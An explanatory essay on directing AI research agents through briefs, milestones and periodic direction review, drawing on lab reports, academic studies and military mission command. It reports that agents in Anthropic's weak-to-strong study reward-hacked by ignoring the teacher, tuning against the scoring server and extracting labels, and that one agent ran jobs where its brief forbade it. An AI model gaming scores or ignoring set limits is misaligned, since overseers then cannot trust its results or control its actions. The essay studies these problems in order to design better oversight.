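# Steering automated research through goals, roadmaps and milestones

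## From checking outputs to correcting direction

In automated research, AI systems do most of the work between a question and a written result. They read earlier papers, write code, run experiments, interpret the results and draft the report. A research agent is an AI system that does this work over hours or weeks, using tools such as a command line and a computing cluster. A research program is a connected series of experiments and results that agents pursue under one goal.

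People can supervise a research program by reading its individual products, such as code, experiments, proofs and papers, which is called output review. They can also do direction review, which means working from summaries and results to decide periodically whether the program should continue, change course or stop. The head of any large laboratory already does some of both. Agents produce more material than their supervisors can read, and one response is to shift human attention toward goals, roadmaps and milestones. People who correct only the direction may still control the research, or they may have handed over most of the decisions that determine its findings along with the detail they don't read.

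### What a research agent does in a day

*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a working set-up for research in mathematics and machine learning. The researcher gives the agent a question with hypotheses and evaluation criteria, the software, data and computing power to study it, and any earlier work. The agent asks clarifying questions, reads the files, writes the project's instructions to a file that it rereads at the start of every session, and drafts a plan. Once the researcher approves the plan, the agent works in a loop. It turns an idea into something testable, implements it, runs the evaluation, records and analyses the outcome, updates a running report and a to-do list, and starts the next experiment without waiting for anyone. Throughout the loop it follows standing rules, such as changing one variable per experiment and running a quick sanity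 check before a full benchmark. The group's longest session lasted over 20 hours. A screenshot from one session shows the agent more than eight hours in, idle until its next scheduled check, with six training runs going in parallel and three monitoring tasks on a timer.

Inside the companies that build them, AI models do work ranging from repairs to whole studies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives an example of each. In the repair, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Anthropic's model Claude some text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days.

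The study addressed an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers, then scored methods by the share of that gap they recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. Claude agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, so the 97% reflects that rubric and scale more than the problem itself.

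### Why reading everything stops working

If an agent finishes an experiment every three hours and a person needs one hour to read it properly, three agents take up all of the reader's time, and a fourth only lengthens the queue. The general rule is Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If reading takes a fifth of a project's time and agents do the rest, *p* is 0.8. Making the agents ten times faster then speeds up the project about 3.6 times, and even infinitely fast agents couldn't speed it up more than fivefold.

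Anthropic has already run into this with software. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human code review became a bottleneck, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but it would have missed the rest, and one model's output now gets its first review from another copy of much the same model.

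Human attention is scarce outside coding too. Anthropic's employees, working with capable models, now generate far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. Moving people from checking outputs to correcting direction therefore reduces one backlog but may create another, because someone also has to choose among the proposals.

### The steering loop

Instead of reading outputs line by line, people steer a research program through five inputs: the research brief, milestones, the budget, the direction review and the decision to continue or stop. The research brief is a written statement of the question, purpose, constraints and resources that the agent works from. A milestone is a result due by a stated point, on which a decision about the program depends. Its acceptance criterion is the test the result must pass for the milestone to count as met.

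| Human input | What people settle | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Research brief | The question, why it matters, what is off limits | How to read the question; methods, data, comparisons, order of work |
| Milestones | Which result is due, when, and by what test | How to reach it; which attempts to abandon |
| Budget | Computing power, money and time | How to divide them among experiments; when to cut a run short |
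| Direction review | Which line of work comes first from now on | What the summary contains; how to carry out the correction |
| Continue or stop | Whether the program gets another period | Nothing formally, though its report supplies most of the grounds |

The loop then repeats with a revised brief or a new milestone. Between two reviews, an agent may make hundreds of the choices in the right-hand column, most of them too small to interest anyone. The choice of what to put in the summary matters more, because the reviewer sees the program largely through that summary. An agent that leaves out a failed comparison influences the next human decision, whether or not the omission involved anything like intent.

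### One project under both regimes

For example, a team training language models might want to know whether deleting near-duplicate pages from the training data makes a small model better at answering questions. The agent would need about forty experiments, because it would have to try several definitions of "near-duplicate" and repeat each training run from different random starting points.

Under output review, the researcher reads each script and each result before the next run starts. In the third script she notices a line that removes every page under fifty words, because very short pages make the similarity measure unreliable. The filter is sensible, but the agent applied it only to the cleaned data. The comparison data still contain thousands of short junk pages, so any improvement might come from removing those pages. She has the agent apply the filter to both sets, and the gain shrinks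 from 1.4 percentage points to 0.6. At an hour per experiment, she spends forty hours reading over the whole project, and the agent is idle for much of that time.

Under direction review, she spends half a day writing a brief. It states the question, the purpose (the team must decide whether to clean the data for its next large model), the constraints and a computing budget. The milestone, due on Friday, is a gain of at least one point on a held-out test, whose questions the agent could not see or tune against while working. The agent finishes all forty experiments by Thursday night and reports a gain of 1.4 points, which meets the milestone. She reviews the result for an hour, asks whether the gain also holds for computer code, and extends the budget. She has spent about five hours in total, and nobody has opened the script that contains the line about short pages.

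How much that matters depends on what the team wanted to know. If it only needs to decide whether to run this cleaning script on the next model's data, the answer is probably right, because the whole script, including the junk removal, did improve the small model. If it wants to publish a claim that duplicates harm language models, the problem is that more than half of the measured effect came from removing junk. The effect of duplicates alone was 0.6, which would have missed the milestone. The held-out test could not expose this, because the gain on unseen questions was real. An instruction in the brief to treat both data sets alike except for duplicates would likely have prevented the problem, but she would have had to think of it in advance, whereas when reviewing outputs she only had to notice the line.

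### How far the shift has gone

Most of the numbers come from the laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents' total running time was below that of people. OpenAI counts runtime in eight-hour days, so if people needed 2.6 hours to read what an agent did in a workday, reading would take up all of their time. Runtime is only a rough guide to the amount of reading, because an agent can spend a long time waiting for a training run. Spending varies widely among researchers. At the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

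OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research institute, that divides AI development into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the tokens (the word fragments that models write). This is consistent with OpenAI's accompanying statement that people still set priorities, but it is weak evidence for it because decisions are short. An agent can drop a line of inquiry in one sentence in the middle of a coding session, which would barely change the share of tokens spent on planning.

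Over six months at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the tasks and left out those with uncertain outcomes, so the exact share should be treated with some caution. Still, OpenAI says that it has now reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and its researchers were still stepping in during the work rather than stating a goal and coming back a week later.

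Anthropic took a different route and graded the work by who leads it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which applies another scale from Epoch AI to the company's internal records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the levels that matter most:

- AL0: no AI involvement.
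- AL3: AI collaborates, and can perform large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works fully autonomously, from finding the problem to deploying the solution.

By August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 roughly matches the one between output review and direction review, but someone who supervises an AL4 task may still read everything it produces. On this reading, direction review had become possible for about a quarter of the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI systems to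 evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

The same release shows how little of the agents' activity people see through the company's monitoring. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks their actions before execution, and a second system examines transcripts afterwards. Business Today reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts in a thousand. According to Mint, that comes to roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a person. At those rates, a person sees one transcript in every one to two million. The monitoring is meant to catch dangerous behavior, so it would not catch an unequal comparison like the one in the invented project, which is bad research but not dangerous. Researchers presumably also read a good deal of their own agents' work outside this monitoring.

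An outside check came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. METR's finding also supports the company's account of the division of labor. Human researchers remain in control and use the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, employees had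 rated themselves around 12 times as productive with the best internal model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which leaves open how independent the check was. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions as a way to avoid handing other developers a roadmap, and promised the company's own analysis within weeks. Still, METR did not simply endorse what it was shown. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those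 models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Outside the laboratories, scientists seem to choose most of their research questions themselves. *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports how Anthropic classified 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Developing ideas and hypotheses made up 4.2% of sessions in Claude's chat and Cowork products and 2.1% in its coding tool, compared with 7.1% of researchers' working time. Data analysis made up 33.7% and 48.1% of sessions, respectively, compared with 27.6% of working time. But the fifty-word rule was introduced during analysis, so a low share for ideas does not mean that people made the decisions on which the findings rest.

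### What people should keep

The laboratories answer that people keep control of the top of the hierarchy. "People still set our research priorities," OpenAI writes, and they also judge which ideas and results to pursue and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sees the core challenge as automating research in a way that keeps people part of the continued improvement. Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI development becomes substantially automated while people still set directions and judge results, or AI systems build their own successors. It thinks the evidence points toward the second.

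Anthropic does not assume that the human share will last, however. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. These were all moments where the person had chosen badly, though, and on a separate set of 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The results suggest that models could already catch some human wrong turns but do not justify letting models choose the direction.

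Zimmer and colleagues' taxonomy runs from Level 0, with no AI, through AI as consultant (Level 1) and as typist (Level 2) to two levels at which agents run experiments. At Level 3, the researcher reviews each output and assigns the next task. At Level 4, the agent works alone under a research plan, while the researcher occasionally inspects the report, adjusts priorities and refines the plan. They consider Level 4 most appropriate when the space of possibilities is large, and they expect researchers to mix levels within a project. They acknowledge that an agent may pursue an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the plan lacks detail, and that a high degree of certainty still requires the researcher to review the work rigorously. Their version of direction review therefore postpones output review to the end and applies it only to results that seem worth keeping. This is much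 more cautious than dropping output review, but it works only if there are few enough results left for the researcher to read.

Some writers on AI safety would go further and organize research around fleets of specialized agents. Each researcher would act somewhat like the director of an institute, receiving updates and requests for guidance from the agents. These writers accept that thousands of parallel attempts may fail, because they want to explore quickly. They also expect early mistakes and want institutions to design quality control with those mistakes in mind.

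Critics in the same field reply that people should guide the work while it happens, not only judge it when it is finished. They argue that a person who only reviews finished work cannot contribute taste or tacit knowledge while choices are still open, and that an organization that sees human review as a bottleneck will eventually try to remove it. Their case is strongest for exploratory research, which has a direction but no fixed destination. No test can show that such work has gone off course, and one early error can spoil every line of work that builds on it. Others doubt that guiding the work requires special methods, since an agent with good judgment and honest reports would need little guidance. The critics answer that nobody would leave even an excellent human researcher without guidance for months.

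OpenAI's intervention figures give the critics some support, because they show people correcting work in progress on tasks that ended well. But they don't show whether a correction at the next review would have worked as well, or how much would have been lost by waiting. The invented project suggests that the loss depends on how far the work has gone. If the researcher had seen the fifty-word rule after three experiments, she would have lost an afternoon. After forty, she would have had to repeat most of the program, and the team might already have spent the money on its next model.

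## What a research brief decides and what it leaves to the agent

No brief can settle every choice in advance, so a longer one is not a complete remedy for problems like the unequal comparison in the invented project on near-duplicate pages. Some parts of a brief also influence an agent far more than others, and people don't always write those parts the most carefully.

### The parts of a brief

A research brief normally includes a question, a purpose, constraints, resources and working rules. The purpose is what people intend to do with the answer. An agent that knows the purpose can choose sensibly when its instructions don't cover a situation. Armies include the commander's intent in their orders for the same reason. Constraints exclude certain answers or methods. Resources are the data, computing power and software, including the starting code, which makes some experiments easy and others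 laborious. Working rules cover matters such as how many things the agent may change at once, what it has to write down, and when it must stop or ask.

Working rules often settle matters of substance, such as when the research stops. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a coding agent searched for prediction models that are easy to interpret. It could edit only one file and was told to keep going until someone stopped it, without pausing to ask whether to continue. Under that rule, the direction of the research is reviewed only if a person remembers to interrupt. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which works on aerospace control problems, can only propose an experiment or stop the research. Each proposal must state, before the run, a hypothesis, an expected mechanism, a comparison with the best earlier result and a numerical threshold for failure. Given the same question,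 these two agents would probably stop at very different points.

Permissions matter in the same way. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) includes two versions of an agent that improves the training of a language model. One may change anything in the training code, while the other may only choose values for a fixed set of 14 settings. The second agent cannot invent a new architecture, however well it understands its goal.

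### Why no brief can be complete

Economists and lawyers have long studied the same difficulty in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do, and what it receives in return, in every possible circumstance, but almost no real contract does. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's actions, and concludes that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Most of the reasons contracts are incomplete also apply to a research brief, even though it is written in prose rather than as a formula.

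Some gaps in a brief exist because nobody thought of the case, as with the fifty-word rule. Others are left because filling them would take too long. If each of the forty experiments involves twenty small choices, and settling each choice in advance takes five minutes, the brief would take about 67 hours to write, whereas the researcher could read every script and result in 40 hours. Still other gaps exist because nobody can describe or check a requirement, such as "find something interesting", well enough to enforce it. Economists call such requirements non-contractible.

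People leave other gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Parties to a contract may leave a term open and plan to renegotiate it, and direction review lets a research program revisit its open choices in the same way. If the program chose which method to scale up in the first week, it would be choosing when it had the least information. Designers may also withhold something they already know. The aerospace agent has a blind mode that hides hints of a good configuration, because a model that sees them may recall the answer instead of searching for it.

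Contract theory deals with people who have interests of their own, whereas an AI agent has, in principle, only the goal its designers gave it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the comparison still holds because the agent pursues the goal as stated. Wherever the stated goal differs from the intended one, agent and designer are in effect working against each other, even if the agent has no interests of its own.

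People can work under incomplete contracts because many of their obligations are unwritten, and lawyers call these implied terms. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from earlier work on AI safety, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. It knocks over a vase in its path because the reward function doesn't include vases. A human mover whose contract also left out vases would walk around it. She knows that a court or her employer would hold her responsible for the damage, or that she would blame herself.

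Research also has implied terms, such as treating both sides of a comparison the same way. Today's agents have learned many of these terms from their training text, so they interpret a brief better than the robot interpreted its reward. But their knowledge has gaps that are hard to predict, so a person writing a brief has to guess which terms the agent will follow without being told.

Adding precise targets wherever possible doesn't solve this, because strong rewards for a measurable task draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this result from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may serve the school better. Likewise, a brief with an exact target for accuracy and a vague request for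 understanding will mostly produce accuracy.

### Ten weeks with one agent

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, record in unusual detail what people told an agent and what it did next. For about ten weeks, a general-purpose language model worked as the sole researcher on a neural network for classifying images. It ran about 100 experiments, one at a time, and used roughly 2,400 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single specialized chip). The network was a vision transformer, a type that normally compares different positions in an image. The agent had to design one that compares only channels, the separate feature maps that the network computes. Most published recipes don't fit this problem, so the agent could not simply reuse them.

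The brief contained the question, the design constraints, limits on model size and compute, a success criterion (accuracy on a fixed set of test images) and some example directions. A separate document of working rules required the agent to change one variable per experiment and to log its motivation before each run and the result afterwards. People intervened nine times, counting the original brief and the decision to stop.

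| When | What people changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Issued the brief and the working rules | The first experiment raised accuracy from 69.7% to 91.1% |
| During phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job and wait for a signal | It stopped treating submitted jobs as finished work |
| After experiment 42 | Gave access to the literature, required a citation or an admission that there was none, permitted code changes | The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76% |
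| Start of phase 2 | Set a harder image collection and a larger model, with advice to retune the training settings | Several earlier findings reversed |
| During phase 2 | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural ideas | No separate measurement |
| During phase 2 | Required a full reading of the log at each session and added a summary written by the agent | Later proposals were more coherent, in the researchers' judgment |
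| Before phase 3 | Required bold structural hypotheses and a check of each one's novelty, and offered five example directions | The agent tried adaptations of all five |
| Start of phase 3 | Moved to ImageNet-1K, a much larger image collection | The agent kept only two of 18 changes |
| End | Stopped the program | |

The list leaves out what Safdar and Saadeldin call passive oversight, the one to two hours a day someone spent watching for breakdowns and getting the agent going again. If this happened every working day for ten weeks, it took 50 to 100 hours, or half an hour to an hour per experiment. Nobody was checking the science during that time, but it still makes the time saved over output review smaller than nine interventions would suggest.

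The first experiment accounts for about four-fifths of the 27-point gain on the first image collection. The agent added a standard type of layer, and the log records this as a change to the configuration, not the code. The people who prepared the starting code had apparently already built in the option, so the agent's largest discovery only required changing a setting. The agent still deserves credit for trying it first.

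Progress then slowed. From experiment 14 to experiment 42, the agent kept only six of 29 changes, which gained an average of 0.17 points each. It continued to propose changes and did not conclude that changing settings had stopped helping. After people gave it the literature and permission to edit code, it cited more than 24 papers, up from none, and introduced eight new mechanisms instead of two. Accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%.

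Part of the jump from 5% to 76% was almost guaranteed, because an agent without permission to change code will rarely change it. Even that restriction is slightly unclear, since the study's overview of the phases lists code editing among the tools of phase 1. The intervention changed the kind of research the agent did and got the program past a plateau, but it did not make a typical experiment more productive. The agent kept 38% of its changes, up from 36%, and the average gain per kept change, leaving out the first experiment, fell from 0.29 to 0.19 points. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that no one can tell whether the papers, the permission or the citation rule caused most of the change.

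The record also shows how little a mere suggestion can achieve. The brief had listed several directions that the agent never took up on its own initiative:

- ensembles of models and repeated runs from different random starting points
- training that becomes gradually harder
- learning from a larger model
- sparse attention, which keeps only the strongest connections
- linear attention and related methods, which cost less to compute

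The agent had read the list but continued to work close to its latest success. Sparse and linear attention reappeared among the five example directions for phase 3, and this time the agent tried both, starting with sparse attention in its first experiment of the phase. The examples were again only suggestions, but hypotheses now had to be bold and structural, and the examples were a convenient way to meet that requirement. Both changes the agent kept in phase 3 came from one of the five directions, low-rank attention, which compresses the comparisons between channels. The five examples thus largely determined what the phase could find, although people had chosen none of the individual experiments.

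The rule for handling results may have been the most influential working rule. After each experiment, the agent compared the new accuracy with that of the best design so far. It kept the change if accuracy had improved and undid it otherwise. Computer scientists call this greedy search, and it can discard useful changes. Suppose a new layer lowers accuracy by 0.3 points at the existing learning rate but raises it by a full point once the rate is adjusted. The agent undoes the change after the first run, so it never tests the layer with the adjusted rate. It also cannot return to an older design or combine two ideas that work only together.

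In phases 2 and 3, every proposal extended the current best design. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the keep-or-discard rule and the rest to the agent, based on qualitative judgment rather than measurement. After a bold idea failed, the agent went back to small changes for several turns, even when the rules allowed another bold attempt. In phase 3, it repeatedly wrote in the log that it should try a fundamentally different approach, then proposed another variation on the old one.

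Caution was not obviously a mistake, either. After the first experiment, the mostly small adjustments in phase 1 added another four points, while all of phase 2 added 1.5. The bold proposals in phase 3 gained 0.26 points altogether, and one of them lost almost 15. The comparison is rough because phase 3 used a harder image collection, but it doesn't suggest that boldness alone would have produced a better network.

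Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that their study was a single run of one agent on one problem, without a human researcher for comparison, and that the phases differed in several respects at once. They expect the same pattern of quick gains, plateau and recovery to appear elsewhere, but nobody has tested this. The evidence that interventions changed the agent's behavior is most convincing where the agent had ignored an option for weeks and took it up right after people changed the rules.

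### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic's study of weak-to-strong supervision compares teams of agents that had the same goal but different instructions, a comparison that Safdar and Saadeldin could not provide. Agents in the study recovered 97% of a performance gap, and two people recovered 23%. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the study in full in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) is a shorter account.

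The problem stands in for the supervision of AI systems that are more capable than people. A small model labels training examples, with mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. Written out, the score, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

PGR = (accuracy of the student − accuracy of the weak teacher) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the weak teacher).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the larger model would reach 80% with correct labels. A student at 64.6% then has a PGR of 0.23, and a student at 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The two researchers spent their week tuning four published methods, and nine Claude agents then had five more days. The agents worked in separate computing environments, shared findings in a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned only the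 score.

The agents could send predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune against the test set, so it was not strictly held out, and the 0.97 may be somewhat inflated. The transfer to other tasks is better evidence. The best method reached 0.94 on judging answers to math problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still twice the human result. The second method reached 0.75 on math and made results worse on code. In both cases, the researchers could adjust settings but not the method itself.

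When Anthropic tested one of the agents' methods in production training on Claude Sonnet 4, performance improved by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective. According to Wen and colleagues, however, it had a PGR of 0.78, so the best method apparently hasn't been tested in production yet. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the tested method too simply, and they warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data at hand.

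The agents also cheated by raising the score without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic describes two cases. In math, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. In coding, an agent ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. Wen and colleagues report that agents also trained with many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Agents also extracted correct labels from the server by changing their answer to a single test question and checking whether the score went up.

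Anthropic disqualified these entries, but nobody on the team had predicted the tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the old ones. A human colleague would have understood that the point was for the strong model to learn from the weak one. The score didn't show whether the strong model had done that or had found the answers elsewhere.

The most useful comparison for anyone writing a brief is between a team of nine agents that were given starting points and a team of nine that were not. Each agent in the first team received a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and measured the variety with Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of agents working in each family. With nine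 agents, this is zero if all of them work in the same family and about 3.2 bits if each works in a different one.

Without suggestions, the agents quickly converged on a few ideas, especially having the strong model train on its own predictions. That team still reached almost three times the human result, but it progressed more slowly and ended lower than the team with different starting points. There was only one team per condition, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Convergence is still a plausible explanation, because nine copies of one model reading the same brief are likely to have the same first idea.

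More detailed direction did not help further. During development, the team had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. Agents working from that pool did much worse, partly because the pool was skewed toward a few favorites and partly because they used computing power on ideas that an early experiment would have ruled out. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding, testing and analyzing also did worse than no workflow. It led agents to start full training runs when a low-compute experiment could first have tested the underlying assumption. Anthropic writes that such structure hurt progress badly, but Wen and colleagues describe these as patterns from development runs that they did not confirm at full scale.

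### How much to write down

The two studies seem to disagree about structure because they tested different kinds. Safdar and Saadeldin found that a fixed template for log entries improved the agent's decisions, and that quality fell when they briefly removed it. The template sets what the agent must justify and record, but leaves it free to decide what to do next. Anthropic's team found that agents did worse with a fixed sequence of steps, which takes that decision away before anyone knows what the idea requires.

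A company's experience with research on recommendation systems fits this reading. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes how engineers first programmed the order in which their agent read, checked and repaired a proposal, but often had to add a branch for a new kind of paper. They then let the agent choose its own path. It sometimes kept reading without settling on a proposal, or reopened a broad investigation after a minor comment from the reviewer. The engineers kept this approach but added one rule, that the agent must first submit a complete proposal and then fix only what blocks approval.

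*Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) provides the most direct test of working rules. A language model adjusted the training settings of a small model over thirty runs of five minutes each, under a keep-or-discard rule, to reduce the small model's error in predicting unseen text. On its own, the language model reduced the error by 0.009. In another group, it also periodically reviewed the search, froze settings that had not helped and wrote advice to try neglected ones. The error fell by 0.006, so the advice had no reliable benefit. In a further group, the language model could also rewrite the search program, for example to prevent the search from repeating recent moves, and the error fell by 0.045.

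Each group had only three repeats, and results in the last group ranged from 0.011 to 0.065, so its weakest run was no better than the best run of the basic version. The more elaborate search also used more computing. The pattern still matches what Safdar and Saadeldin found. Advising the agent to explore had little effect, while a rule that forced it to explore changed what it tried.

The goal stayed much the same in all these experiments, but changing the permissions, starting points and search rules made a large difference to the research. None varied the goal while keeping the rules fixed, so they don't show whether the goal or the rules matter more. Still, someone who words the question carefully but copies the working rules from the last project leaves much of the steering to chance.

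A good brief should therefore be exact about the purpose, what would not count as an answer, and which comparisons must be fair. "The strong model must learn from the teacher's labels" would have been a valuable sentence in Anthropic's project, as would "treat both data sets alike except for duplicates" in the invented one. The brief can leave methods and the order of work open, but if several agents work in parallel, it can give each a different starting point. If people want the agent to try a particular direction, they should make it a requirement and say how much of the budget it gets. Because an agent may follow its instructions less closely over a long program, the exact parts should be short enough for it to reread often.

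An agent may disobey even an exact instruction. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent started training jobs on a shared login computer although the brief expressly prohibited it, and the problem ended only when a script began to reject such commands. The AgentX engineers gave their agent more freedom over its investigation but likewise kept permissions, budgets and output checks in software it did not control.

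## Mission command as a model for directing research agents

Army commanders have long had to direct people they cannot watch. Many Western armies use mission command, in which a commander states what an operation should achieve and why, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. In the opposite approach, detailed command, the commander also prescribes the steps. A research brief that gives a purpose and leaves the methods open works much like mission command, so it matters how well the doctrine has worked with people and whether the conditions it depends on hold for AI agents.

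### Why the Prussians gave up detailed orders

The doctrine comes from Prussia, where it became known as *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), doctrine manual ADP 6-0, traces it to the reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, draws on German historians and places the decisive step later. In December 1858, Prussia's regent told his generals to stop intervening too early in their subordinates' work. He argued that officers who never made decisions would not learn independence, and that superiors who kept intervening would go on doing their previous job. Some officers objected that modern infantry attacks were too complex to leave to individual judgment. The army rejected their view in its 1888 manual, but the dispute continued into the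 next century.

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, thought that no plan could be relied on beyond the first encounter with the main enemy force. He also warned that a commander who kept intervening would take on more work than he could do. The U.S. Army adds that subordinates on the spot often understand the situation better than their superiors. All three points apply to research agents, because experiments upset plans, people can't keep up with the number of decisions, and the agent has read logs that its supervisor hasn't.

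Slow communications were another reason to give subordinates independence, but this reason does not apply to research agents. Between the world wars, German officers debated whether radio had made independence less necessary. The historian Marco Sigg later studied three German divisions of the Second World War and found little *Auftragstaktik* at the lower levels, apparently in part because communications had improved. A supervisor can interrupt an agent at any time. The only limit is her attention, so the case for leaving the agent alone is weaker when she has time to spare.

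### Intent, orders and backbriefs

The Army bases mission command on seven principles. Most of them have at least a rough equivalent in a research program.

| Principle | Meaning in the Army | Closest equivalent for research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | People can perform their tasks to standard | Results on similar research tasks |
| Mutual trust | Commanders and subordinates rely on each other, after shared experience | People's confidence in the agent, based on its record |
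| Shared understanding | Everyone has a common view of the situation, the problem and the purpose | The brief, the project files and the agent's explanation of its plan |
| Commander's intent | A short statement of purpose and desired end state | The purpose and end state in the brief |
| Mission orders | Orders that emphasize results over methods | Milestones that leave the method open |
| Disciplined initiative | A duty to depart from a plan that no longer fits, within the intent | Permission to change the plan, with a duty to report it |
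| Risk acceptance | Commanders decide which risks are worth taking | A budget that allows for failed experiments |

A commander's intent explains why the operation matters to the larger campaign (the purpose) and describes the conditions that should exist when it is over (the end state). The commander may add key tasks that the force as a whole must complete to reach the end state. The intent also sets the limits within which subordinates may use their initiative. The Army wants commanders to write it themselves, in no more than a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) says that Australian doctrine also includes the method in the intent. The risk is that a subordinate who has to abandon the method then fails the intent too.

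The order "Hold the bridge so that enemy reinforcements can't reach the town before noon" states a purpose as well as a task. If the enemy starts crossing at a ford upstream, soldiers given this order know that the ford now matters more, while soldiers told only to hold the bridge may keep guarding it. The Army's example is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communication lines and blocked roads wherever they had landed, which helped to protect the landings on the coast. The Army chose this example because it ended well, so it doesn't show how often such improvisation fails.

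In a backbrief, subordinates tell their commander how they intend to carry out an order before they act on it. An exchange between two Union generals in the American Civil War shows why this is useful. In April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and do as much damage as possible to the enemy's resources. He left Sherman free to do this "in your own way" but asked for his plan as early as possible. Six days later, Sherman wrote back, restating the aim and promising not to let side issues distract him. He also said he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. This showed Grant that Sherman understood how his campaign supported the others, which repeating the order would not have done.

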